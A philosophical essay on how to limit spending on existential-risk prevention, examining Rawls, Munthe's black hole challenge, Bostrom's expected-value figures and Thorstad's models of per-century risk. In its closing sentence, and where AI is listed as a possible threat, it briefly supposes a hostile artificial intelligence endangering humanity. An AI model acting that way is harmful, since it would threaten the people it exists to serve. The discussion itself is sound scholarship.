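# Ideal Theory and Pragmatic Reasoning in the Ethics of Catastrophic and Existential Risk

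## What do ideal and pragmatic reasoning mean in decisions about catastrophe?

The ethics of catastrophic and existential risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with disasters that could kill much of humanity, end the species or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers in this field ask how much people alive today should spend on preventing such disasters, given that most are unlikely and poorly understood, and that the money could do other good. Some reason about ideal agents, who have the time, knowledge and cooperation to do whatever turns out to be right, while others reason pragmatically about officials who have a deadline, incomplete evidence and neighbours who may not help.

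Public bodies face this question when they decide how to spend their budgets. In a simplified example with hypothetical figures, a health ministry has €100 million left to allocate. Judging by past projects, spending it all on clean drinking water would save about 2,000 lives. The ministry could instead fund work against an engineered pandemic, which will probably never happen but might kill everyone if it did.

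### Some terms and a sum

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover would count. The second half of this definition is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, which Schmidt and Barrett (2023) quote in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large share of humanity that would probably not end the species, such as a pandemic that kills one person in ten. The boundaries of these categories are not sharp. Schmidt and Barrett avoid the term "existential risk" because they find that the cases short of extinction shade into other lasting changes in how well the future goes.

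The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the pandemic programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it would save 800 lives in expectation, so the water has the higher expected value. But Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is 10^14 if humanity never leaves Earth, or roughly 10,000 for every person now living. Multiplying that number by one in ten million makes the programme worth ten million lives, 5,000 times as much as the water.

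The ranking therefore depends on who counts, since the probability stays the same. Schmidt and Barrett advise considerable skepticism about such population estimates. They also point out that some views in population ethics deny that a future is better for containing more happy lives. On those views, most of the ten million would be left out of the total.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism makes it the first priority. Neither view follows from the arithmetic alone, and longtermism does not require maximising expected value. Schmidt and Barrett rest the standard case on a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can outweigh, and they allow decision rules that are risk-averse or discount tiny probabilities.

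### Rawls's distinction

The political philosopher John Rawls introduced the contrast between ideal and non-ideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where his subject was just institutions, not extinction. According to Laura Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), two assumptions define his ideal theory. The first is that everyone complies with the demands of justice that apply to them. The second is that natural and historical conditions are favourable, meaning that society is economically and socially developed enough for justice to be achievable. Non-ideal theory covers cases where either assumption fails.

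In the ministry's case, ideal theory would assume that every state follows the rules on dangerous pathogens and can afford safe laboratories. Non-ideal theory would cover a state that hides a weapons programme, as well as a well-meaning state that cannot afford air filters. Even if both of Rawls's assumptions held, states could still be badly wrong about risks, such as how often viruses escape.

Later writers have defined the terms in several ways. Jacob Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, defines ideal theory only as the attempt to characterise perfect justice, with no commitment to full compliance or anything else. Valentini argues that philosophers have used one name for three separate debates.

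One debate is about full and partial compliance. Imagine that forty countries agree to fund a network for spotting new diseases and each works out its fair share, but only ten pay. Another country could now pay its share, pay more to help cover the gap, or decide that the scheme has failed and pay less. Valentini finds that none of these answers fits every case. In this example, if each additional clinic catches outbreaks by itself, paying more makes people safer. But if the network works only when nearly every border has a clinic, even paying the fair share may achieve nothing. Valentini tentatively suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their power, but admits that this leaves open what "reasonably" means. Climate policy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

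Valentini's contrast between utopian and realistic theory concerns how many facts about human beings a theorist should take into account. At the utopian end, G. A. Cohen held that principles of justice do not depend on facts. Rawls allowed for moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists also want to include selfishness, corruptibility and existing power. If we assume only the facts Rawls allowed for, the right policy may well be a worldwide ban on experiments that make pathogens more contagious, with inspectors free to enter any laboratory. If we also assume that armies are secretive, the best treaty available may be a voluntary register.

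A theorist loses something by moving either way along this scale. Valentini imagines a society where justice requires the rich to give away 60% of their income. A theorist who makes allowance for their selfishness might ask for 1%. The rich may actually pay that, but the low figure will hide how much they still owe. Valentini agrees with Joseph Carens that the right amount of idealisation depends on what the theory is for. If that is correct, the ministry can measure the world's shortfall against the inspected ban and base next year's plan on the register without contradicting itself.

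Valentini's remaining contrast is between end-state theory, which describes the goal, and transitional theory, which is about the next steps. A world without nuclear weapons is an end state. Which warheads to scrap first, and whether to scrap any before a rival does, are transitional questions. Uneven disarmament at the start could make war more likely, even if the end state would be safer. Valentini adds that some routes are morally impermissible even when they are quick, and her example is a path to justice through civil war.

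### Does reform need a perfect target?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubted that reformers need a description of the end state at all. In Valentini's reconstruction, he first claimed that ranking real options does not require a description of perfect justice. We can see that a society with racial discrimination is less just than the same society without it, much as we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of the tallest on Earth. He also claimed that such a description is not enough to rank two imperfect societies, because it does not supply a measure of how far each falls short. By this reasoning, the ministry can compare water work with pandemic work without asking what a perfectly safe world would be like.

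Rawls had taken the opposite view, that non-ideal theory has nothing to aim at until theorists have identified the ideal, at least in outline. A. John Simmons defended him in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Simmons accepted the point about the two mountains, but replied that the higher of two lesser peaks is the better one to climb only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest. A climber who always walks uphill can end up on a foothill, with a gorge between him and the highest peak. Simmons also held that a proposed reform has to be morally permissible and likely to succeed, and that nobody can judge success without knowing what would count as success.

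Much of this conflict disappears once we distinguish, as Barrett does, between an ideal as a benchmark for comparing societies and an ideal as a target for long-term reform. Sen's mountain analogy is about ideals as benchmarks, while Simmons's reply is about ideals as targets. Valentini reports that even most of Rawls's defenders accept both of Sen's claims about benchmarks.

The blog post *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) considers a case closer to catastrophe, in which people can reach a more just state in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow. It argues that theorising about such choices requires an ideal of justice. Making the choice requires judging how much later generations would gain, how much the present one would lose, and whether it is permissible to impose that loss. These judgements are hard, but none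 of them obviously requires a description of the best possible society. Schmidt and Barrett are also doubtful about blueprints, because people predict the distant future badly. They suggest trying to make institutions better at improving themselves.

Extinction doesn't fit the mountain picture well, because it closes every path at once. A ministry has reason to avoid it whichever peak is the highest, so Sen looks right on this point. The other part of the definition of existential risk, "loss of humanity's potential", is harder for his view because it means nothing without some idea of what humanity could have become. People with different ideals could disagree about whether a stable, comfortable world that never achieves anything more is an existential catastrophe or a success.

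### Munthe's contrast

Rawls and his critics mostly argued about what to assume about society. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Christian Munthe (2019) instead distinguishes two ways that someone who takes existential risk seriously might justify not spending everything on it (the "black hole" of his title). The first is a moral reason within an ethical theory of risk, which would hold for any agent who accepts the theory. The second is a reason to modify how the theory is applied, based on facts about the people and institutions that have to apply it.

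Munthe uses "knowledge gap" to mean missing or imprecise knowledge of facts that bear on a decision. His "price of precaution" is the sum of what an agent loses by being careful: the direct cost of investigating a danger, the indirect cost of any new risks the investigation creates, and the opportunity cost of benefits that arrive late or never. He also has his own definition of "existential risk", which is a knowledge gap that includes the possibility, or some vague likelihood, of an extremely bad and often irreversible outcome. This definition involves no exact probability, and the victims need not be human. Someone who values ecosystems for their own sake could count the destruction of nearly all of them as such an outcome.

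His agricultural example illustrates a reason inside the theory. A new crop technology would reduce pesticide use, but nobody knows its long-term effects on the surrounding ecology. More study would reduce that uncertainty, but farmers would keep spraying in the meantime, and the harm from spraying counts against more study. This reason would hold even for an agent with perfect discipline and unlimited patience.

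Munthe illustrates pragmatic reasoning with passwords. A security system that requires long, complicated and unique passwords seems safest in theory, but people write them down and leave the notes lying around, so a less demanding system can protect them better. If the system is so lax that everyone can use "qwerty12345", however, it gives no protection. Any adjustment has to preserve what made the original proposal worth having, which Munthe acknowledges is the difficult part.

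Reasoning becomes pragmatic when limits on the agents change how they apply a theory, because they cannot finish the calculation in time, would make mistakes in it, or would lose interest halfway through. Ignorance alone does not make reasoning pragmatic. The people deciding about the new crop are ignorant, but Munthe's theory takes account of that, because finding out more is one of the options they have to weigh. Expected value is also a rule for agents who do not know what will happen.

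### Criteria, procedures and Hare's two levels

An older philosophical approach makes room for such limits by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method by which an agent should choose. R. M. Hare did the most to show how the two can differ, in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

Hare was a utilitarian who thought that moral thinking happens at two levels. At the critical level, a person tries to reason like an "archangel", his name for a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The archangel considers every consequence for everyone and picks the best act. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple learned principles that they feel bound by, without calculating consequences. Hare's "prole" can think only in this way. Real people are somewhere in between, and they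 use their better moments of critical thinking to choose which principles to live by and to settle conflicts between them. They should choose the principles whose general acceptance would do the most good among human beings as they are.

Suppose an epidemiologist on night duty at the ministry has a standing order to raise the alarm within 24 hours of any cluster of more than five unexplained pneumonia cases. Most clusters turn out to be nothing, and on some nights an ideal reasoner would wait because raising the alarm has lower expected value. The standing order may still be the right one to give her, since an officer who weighed each cluster afresh would be slow, tired and biased towards conclusions that let her go home. Valentini similarly argues that a theory of what soldiers ought to do on the battlefield has to allow for what they can know and bear there.

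Hare's levels do not match the distinction between criteria and procedures exactly. Critical thinking is a slow procedure, whereas a criterion could be correct even if nobody reasoned by it. A more awkward problem is that nobody can revise a rule about extinction after it fails. The ministry will apply the pneumonia rule to hundreds of clusters and can revise it when it works badly. Defenders of a rule about extinction have to rely on argument, models and near misses, with much less of the trial and error that usually supports a rule of thumb.

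### "Non-ideal" and "pragmatic"

In a note, Munthe pairs ideal with theory and non-ideal with pragmatics, as if these were a single distinction. That suits his article, but it combines two problems, non-compliance and limited time or judgement, that can occur independently. If states had flawless judgement and unlimited time, but one of them broke a treaty on pathogens, the rest would face Rawls's problem of partial compliance without needing short cuts in their reasoning. If every state kept the treaty, but the officials who run it had forty alerts to read before morning, those officials would badly need short cuts despite full compliance.

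Non-ideal theory is reasoning about what agents should do when others do not comply or conditions are unfavourable. Pragmatic reasoning means adjusting how agents apply a theory to allow for their limited time, knowledge and attention.

Some cases involve both. Jacob Levy's *There Is No Such Thing as Ideal Theory* (2016) rejects any sharp line between ideal and non-ideal theory, and so rejects the hope of settling pure principles first and then compromising with the flawed political world. Pragmatic reasoning has no sharp boundary either. Munthe's description of pragmatics covers both plans that people would mismanage and plans that they would resist, and resistance from someone who owes cooperation is non-compliance. It helps to apply the terms to reasons rather than to whole decisions. If laboratories keep failing to report accidents, some may be unable to cope with a twenty-page form,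 which is a pragmatic reason to shorten it. Others may be hiding accidents, and the case for inspecting those laboratories belongs to non-ideal theory.

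## Why does existential risk seem to claim every resource?

The health ministry's pandemic programme would save more lives in expectation than clean water if we count 10^14 future people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses a figure a hundred times larger. He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people throughout. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. With this figure, the ministry's programme would save a billion lives in expectation, compared with 2,000 for clean water.

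The billion-year figure comes from Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and extinction would cut off almost all of its possible history. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

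### Checking Bostrom's figures

Bostrom also estimates how much life there could be if humanity spread to other stars, and if most future minds ran on computers. The distances and densities in his notes imply about 3 × 10^19 stars within reach, assuming one Sun-sized star for every hundred solar masses of ordinary matter. His estimates of life follow by multiplying up from that number.

| Bostrom's figure | Working | Result |
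|---|---|---|
| 10^16 lives on Earth | 10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life | 10^16 |
| 10^34 years of biological human life in the reachable universe | 3 × 10^19 stars × 1 habitable planet per 1,000 stars × 10^18 life-years per planet | 3 × 10^34 |
| 10^54 life-years for minds on computers | 3 × 10^19 stars × 10^42 operations a second × 5 billion years ÷ operations in one year of a brain | 1.5 × 10^54 |
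| 10^71 operations for those minds | 10^54 life-years × 10^17 operations a second × 3 × 10^7 seconds a year | 3 × 10^78 |
| 10^8 lives from cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point | 10^-8 × 10^16 lives | 10^8 |
| 10^20 lives from cutting it by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point | 10^-20 × 1% × 10^52 lives | 10^30 |

Two of these figures are wrong, though neither error makes his case look stronger. The figure of 10^71 operations is too low, probably because Bostrom multiplied life-years by operations per second without converting years into seconds. This doesn't affect the number of life-years. In the last row, he gives the estimate of 10^52 computer-based lives only a 1% chance of being correct and says that the tiny reduction in risk would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. On his own assumptions, it would be worth ten billion times that much.

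The inputs are much less certain than the multiplication. Bostrom admits that the share of stars with habitable planets is debatable, but says that an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion. The moral assumptions matter more. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person will exist anyway. He presents this as a simplified version of one class of theories, and in a note leaves open how such theories should handle infinite values and extremely small chances.

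Bostrom concludes that "one might" argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, even the certain rescue of a billion people. He does not say that anyone should spend everything on reducing that risk. He offers Maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. But it is hard to see how his arithmetic would leave any resources for them.

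### Munthe's argument

The black hole challenge is the demand that a theory which treats existential risk as urgent also justify some limit on the resources it gives to that risk. Munthe poses it without relying on Bostrom's numbers, starting from the fact that everyone who makes a decision faces a knowledge gap. The size of the gap depends partly on the decision-maker's standards. For example, a well-established estimate that a vaccine will prevent 1,000 to 3,000 deaths leaves no gap for an official who only needs a rough number, but it leaves a large one if the official's rules require an exact number.

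Someone who doesn't know enough can decide anyway, or wait and try to learn more. Waiting has disadvantages, so at some point making a decision matters more than slightly improving it. Institutions usually set that point by rule. Courts have procedures for ending a case, and drug regulators specify in advance what kind of evidence a manufacturer must supply. Nobody can prove that the rule stops the inquiry at exactly the right moment, but Munthe thinks such a system can be good enough.

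This stops working, he argues, when the decision involves an "ultimate harm", meaning the destruction of everything or almost everything of value. The benefits we lose by waiting seem trivial compared with making sure that we aren't about to destroy everything, so we should study the danger for another year. Some doubt will remain at the end of that year, and the same reason will apply again, so each existential risk could absorb all the time and money there is.

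Bostrom gives a reason to expect the doubt to remain. Suppose a scientific panel puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the panel has made a serious mistake, and that if it has, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then contributes one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the panel's own estimate. The ministry could hire another panel to check the first, but that panel could be wrong too.

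The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed that precautions should be efficient, meaning that we should reach our chosen level of protection at the lowest cost. This would not solve the problem because, as Munthe objects, it leaves the choice of level completely open. A ministry that wants the greatest possible protection could buy the cheapest air filters available and still spend its entire budget on them.

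### Pascal's wager

Munthe made an earlier version of this complaint in February 2015 on his blog, Philosophical Comment, where he asked why people who worry about existential risk don't all go to mass. He was alluding to Pascal's wager, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* defines as an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. Pascal thought it rational to bet on God whatever the evidence, because if God exists, belief brings eternal salvation and disbelief brings eternal damnation.

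Munthe found the same pattern in arguments for projects such as research on moving humanity to other planets. A technology might prevent an extremely bad catastrophe. If that catastrophe were coming, it would be extremely good to have the technology, so we have good reason to spend heavily on developing it. The argument can be made for any possible disaster with a possible remedy. It leaves out the likelihood that the money will achieve nothing, and what the same money could do about poverty. The same reasoning would apparently also support religious practice, which Pascal recommended as a way of acquiring belief.

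Munthe later described the posts as slightly tongue-in-cheek, but they led to a debate with the mathematician Olle Häggström, who commented on Munthe's talk at the Institute for Futures Studies' seminar *The Price of Precaution* (2015) and answered him in the book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). In his 2019 article, Munthe calls this the only published response and attributes three replies to Häggström.

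Häggström started with the familiar objection to Pascal's wager that different religions make incompatible demands on people who want to escape damnation, so the wager does not support following any one of them. Munthe answered that we can imagine just as many catastrophes. Either they support no particular project, or we should put everything into the first project that comes to mind. But if we do that, we have equal reason to commit ourselves to the nearest religion.

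Munthe's answer would be hard to resist if the stakes were infinite, because a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward has the same expected value as an even chance of it. But Bostrom's numbers are finite, so the ministry can compare two projects by how much each would lower the total risk. It can also fund both. A god may forbid the worship of other gods, but searching for asteroids doesn't usually make pandemics more likely. This helps the ministry divide its budget for existential risk, but it doesn't limit how large that budget should be.

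Häggström also said that the evidence for hell is much worse than the evidence for existential risks. Munthe takes this to be an appeal to a *de minimis* threshold, a level below which a risk is too small to count, and he considers any such threshold arbitrary. He also thinks it odd to ignore a danger because it is uncertain, when the whole argument for urgency was that a massive harm matters even when it is uncertain. Häggström could ask for a certain quality of evidence instead. But to say what quality, he would have to say how much we should spend on getting evidence, which was Munthe's original question.

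On this point Häggström seems to me to be right about a good many risks.

The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people who work on AI safety mostly don't believe the danger is remote, and that Pascal's problem is unlikely to arise for risks of one in ten or one in a hundred. Bostrom describes estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical, though he stresses that they are subjective. We don't need a threshold to distinguish a one-in-ten danger from a one-in-a-trillion danger, since the probabilities already do that. But even when a risk is large, any single project may barely change it. The ministry's programme lowers the chance of extinction by only one in ten million, however likely extinction is.

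Expertise might help to separate serious warnings from inventions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the worry that heeding tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything by saying that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. Its model is the group of engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. This is a sensible reason to heed a rocket engineer's warning and ignore one based on a bad dream, but it doesn't tell us how many years of further testing the engineer's warning justifies.

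Häggström's remaining reply was that he wanted only a moderate effort and believed other advocates did too. Munthe doubts this because Bostrom calls preventing existential risk a global priority. Even if this is true, Munthe says, advocates still have to explain why a harm terrible enough to justify one research institute doesn't justify a thousand. This is Munthe's strongest answer, because advocates can ask for a moderate effort without having a reason to stop there.

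Häggström does accept one kind of limit, because he thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their expected value. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile blog review of his book, describes his example of an American president who learns of a one-in-a-million risk that a lunatic in Germany will set off a doomsday weapon. The president can prevent this by destroying Germany with nuclear weapons. With 10^16 lives at stake, the attack would save ten billion people in expectation and kill about 80 million. Häggström would refuse to attack. Most people would surely agree, but a prohibition on mass killing doesn't determine how much to spend on telescopes.

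The exchange seems to have gone little further in print, although Munthe discussed the subject again in a podcast interview, *Munthe on the Precautionary Principle and Existential Risk*.

### How much can a study be worth?

We can use an invented example to test the claim that we are never justified in ending an investigation. A new technology brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe, but there is a 1% chance that it will cause a loss of 20,000. Using it now has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000, or −101. Abstaining has a value of 0, so if we can't find out more, we should abstain.

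Suppose that a perfect study would reveal whether the technology is safe. There is a 99% chance that the study finds it safe, in which case we use it and gain 100. Otherwise, we abstain and get 0. The study therefore raises our expected value from 0 to 99, so we should never give up more than 99 for it.

If the loss were 20 trillion, using the technology without the study would be far more reckless, but the study would still be worth 99, because a bad result would only lead us to abstain, which we would have done anyway. In general, if the benefit is B, the loss is L and the probability of disaster is p, a perfect study is worth the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B. In this example, its value rises with the loss until the loss reaches 9,900, and stays at 99 after that.

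We also don't need to know the probability, because (1 − p)B cannot be greater than B whatever p is, so the study cannot be worth more than 100. This matters because existential risks, in Munthe's sense, need not come with exact probabilities. In a note, he dismisses the value-of-information approach, the kind of calculation used here, as mostly inert or arbitrary. He grants that it can identify some gaps that are not worth closing, but says it leaves most unresolved. This is too pessimistic for technologies that we can safely do without. The calculation leaves out any separate moral duty to be well informed, which his theory includes, but he would have to explain why that duty should grow without limit when abstaining already removes the danger.

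An asteroid is different because we can't decline the risk. Suppose one has a one-in-a-million chance of striking Earth and killing everyone, and a study would let us deflect it. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the study is worth 8,000 lives. If 10^16 lives are at stake, it is worth 10 billion. The ministry can save a life with clean water for €50,000. At that rate, it should be willing to pay €400 million for the study in the first case and €500 trillion in the second, which is several years of world output.

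Even then, spending on existential risk has a limit in theory. A ministry that maximises expected value should move its next €100 million back to water once spending it on existential risk would save fewer than 2,000 lives in expectation. That point comes when €100 million lowers the chance of extinction by less than one in four million if the ministry counts only people alive today, or by less than two in ten trillion if it counts 10^16 lives. No one can tell a project that lowers the risk by two in ten trillion from one that does nothing, so unless the ministry discounts very small probabilities, this limit will hardly ever stop it from spending more on existential risk.

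It would have another reason to keep some of the water running, since people without water cannot build rockets. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than for its direct benefit to those people. A strict maximiser could therefore fund wells for the strange reason that they contribute to asteroid defence.

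### When abstaining is also dangerous

The ceiling of 99 holds only if abstaining is safe. In his 2015 slides, *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe observes that the reason for precaution "cuts both ways". We may need new medicines, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence or space technology to prevent another extreme disaster. If so, halting their development could itself impose an extreme risk.

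Suppose that without the new technology there is a 0.5% chance of another disaster, also with a loss of 20,000, which the technology would prevent if it is safe. Abstaining is now worth −100, slightly better than using the technology without a study, which is worth −101. With a perfect study, we have a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of having to abstain at −100, which comes to 98. The study is therefore worth 198, twice as much as before. If each disaster would instead cause a loss of 2 billion, the study is worth about 9.9 million. Its value no longer has a ceiling, because abstaining now also risks a disaster, and the study can help us avoid it.

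But if doing without the technology is dangerous, waiting for it is dangerous too. If the other disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in each year of delay, and another year of research would reduce the danger from the technology by only one in ten thousand, we should stop the research and decide. This is true whether the loss is 20,000 or 10^16 lives, since the size of the loss multiplies the risk of waiting and the benefit of research equally. Munthe's argument assumed that nothing could make a prompt decision more important than certainty about an ultimate harm, but the threat of a different ultimate harm can. This limits how long we should wait, though not how much we should spend in the meantime.

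Munthe's slides discuss the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN that some people feared would cause a cosmic disaster. If we lose only some physics by leaving it switched off, a safety study can be worth no more than that physics, and the black hole challenge fails. Artificial intelligence is a harder case, because Munthe lists it both as a possible threat to civilisation and as a possible protection against other threats. The danger of delaying AI can be a reason to end the safety research, but the resources needed to make the technology safe may keep growing with the stakes.

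The challenge applies fully to his remaining example, space technology as a "rescue option" for a species that may wreck its planet or be hit by a meteorite. Staying on Earth doesn't remove the danger, and we can always build another rocket. As long as all future lives count and each rocket makes extinction slightly less likely, expected value gives us almost no reason to stop building them.

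## Can an ideal theory of risk set the limit?

If the health ministry maximises expected value and counts every future life, it has almost no reason to stop building rockets. Some philosophers have tried to supply a reason to stop by changing the weight a theory gives to precautions. Others have questioned how much survival is worth when more dangers lie ahead, or whether a tiny probability of an enormous benefit should count in full. Such reasons would apply even to ideal agents.

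### Proportionate precaution

A precautionary principle tends to forbid everything if it has no rule about the downsides of precautions. If a ministry must avoid any action that could end in disaster, it can't approve a new crop with unknown ecological effects, but it also can't let farmers keep spraying pesticide. Steel calls this problem inconsistency, while Munthe calls it decisional paralysis. Steel would require precautions to be proportionate, but his efficiency rule doesn't set the level of protection, and Munthe thinks only an ethical theory can determine it.

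Munthe's own theory begins with a moral reason to find out more before acting, because he thinks responsible agents do so. Steel defends a similar reason with historical evidence that the quality of information matters. The ministry has to balance this reason against the crop's benefits, and Munthe gives more weight to avoiding risks than to securing benefits.

In the simplest version, this weight increases with the size of the possible harm. For example, the weight of each death might double whenever the death toll grows tenfold. Each death in an extinction of 8 billion people would then count 128 times as much as each death in an accident that killed 800. Munthe recognises that progressive weighting makes the black hole challenge worse, since the largest harms already had the strongest claim on the budget.

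### The "good enough" option

Munthe places more hope in a second proposal, in which how much it is acceptable to sacrifice for precaution depends on whether a "good enough" option is available. He imagines ten options for a new technology. O0 is to use it immediately and O9 is never to use it. The options in between are to spend increasing amounts of time and money on research before deciding.

Suppose O5, perhaps a four-year field trial, is good enough given everything at stake, including the value of making a well-founded decision. Doing less research is then irresponsible, and harder to excuse than if O5 weren't available. The options from O6 upwards cost too much when O5 is good enough. The ministry should therefore run the trial and then decide about the crop, knowing that it would have learned more from a longer trial.

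The acceptable delay also depends on how good the current options are. If a disease has no treatment, doctors should delay a new drug only briefly for testing, even though it might turn out to be worse than the disease. They can wait longer if a decent treatment already exists.

This depends on what "good enough" means. Munthe finds it implausible that the standard is relative, so that every decision has some reasonable compromise among the available options. If people already lived to 300 and a risky technology might extend their lives to 400 or 500, every option would be more than good enough, and hardly any added risk would be worth taking. If the choice were between life expectancies of 30, 40 and 50, no option would be good enough. A relative standard also fails against existential risk, because when one side has almost infinite weight, the only "compromise" is to devote everything to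 reducing the risk.

He therefore prefers an absolute standard, under which precaution beyond some fixed point would become drastically harder to justify, however terrible the danger. We wouldn't have to give up clean drinking water or effective antibiotics to prepare for a migration to other stars.

But making it drastically harder to justify going beyond O5 doesn't rule it out, since 10^16 future lives would still be enough to justify it. The limit holds only if, at some point, additional lives stop strengthening the case for precaution, and Munthe doesn't explain why they would. His examples of water and antibiotics show why we might want a limit, but someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic will say that our reluctance to give these up is a mistake.

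Munthe admits that he hasn't worked out what makes an option good enough, and that this may be impossible. A finished account would bind everyone who accepts his theory, rich or poor, but he expects it to be controversial. He ends up slightly preferring limits that institutions set in advance for pragmatic reasons.

### The value of surviving one century

The philosopher David Thorstad looks for a limit without changing the ethics. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he lets his opponents maximise expected value and count every happy life, but questions their view of the future. Many of them believe the present is very dangerous. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave human extinction a median chance of 19%. Thorstad argues that greater danger does not usually make reducing it more valuable.

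His simplest model treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction. Each century that humanity survives has a value of v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

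Now suppose that a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. It raises our chance of surviving this century by fr. If we do survive, we gain v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk has cancelled out, so the value of a given proportional cut doesn't depend on how large the risk is. If r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v. If r is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v. The gain is 0.1v in both cases. A higher risk gives the project more to prevent, but also makes us more likely to lose whatever we save. Even removing this century's risk altogether would be worth only v.

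The pessimist's case is even weaker if we measure cuts in percentage points, which some of Thorstad's readers may find fairer than comparing proportional cuts, because halving a large risk could be harder than halving a small one. Each point is worth v/(100r), so it is worth a tenth as much at a risk of 20% as at a risk of 2%.

Suppose that in this model v is 8 billion lives of a century each and the risk is a constant 20%. Survival is then worth 40 billion lives, so a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million saves 4,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as the water would save. The same programme was worth a billion lives when the ministry assumed that 10^16 people would follow us. The ministry should now go back to water once another €100 million lowers the chance of extinction by less than one in twenty million. Under its earlier assumption, it would have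 continued until the reduction fell below two in ten trillion.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to the case for reducing risk. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth from 20% gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut gains 4.5v. The gains become enormous only when the risk is much lower. At 0.02% per century, squared growth makes the same proportional cut worth about 5 million v. If value stays constant across centuries, a project that somehow reduced the risk in every century by a tenth would gain only five-ninths of v from a starting risk of 20%.

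### The time of perils

Pessimists can avoid this problem if the high risk is temporary. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, many of them believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has powerful technology but hasn't yet learned to control it. They expect that if we survive this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

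fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is what we gain during the perils, and it never exceeds v. Nearly all the value is in the second term, which covers the safe centuries afterwards. If the perils last only this century, with a risk of 20%, and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, surviving the perils is worth 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of surviving, so it is worth 200v, 2,000 times as much as in the simple model.

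The table gives the value of that cut for other cases. The one-century column comes from the formula, and the others are Thorstad's.

| Risk per century after the perils | 1 century of perils | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad mistakenly writes that two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.1% make the cut worth 160 centuries, but his formula and table give 16.

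The perils need to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life after that. The other faces the same danger every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the weekend, so they would do better to enjoy the weekend.

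Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon enough. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country. That difference is too small to explain a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a better argument. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and the risk should eventually fall. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame new technology. It also assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists deny.

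Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. A few colonies on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile artificial intelligence.

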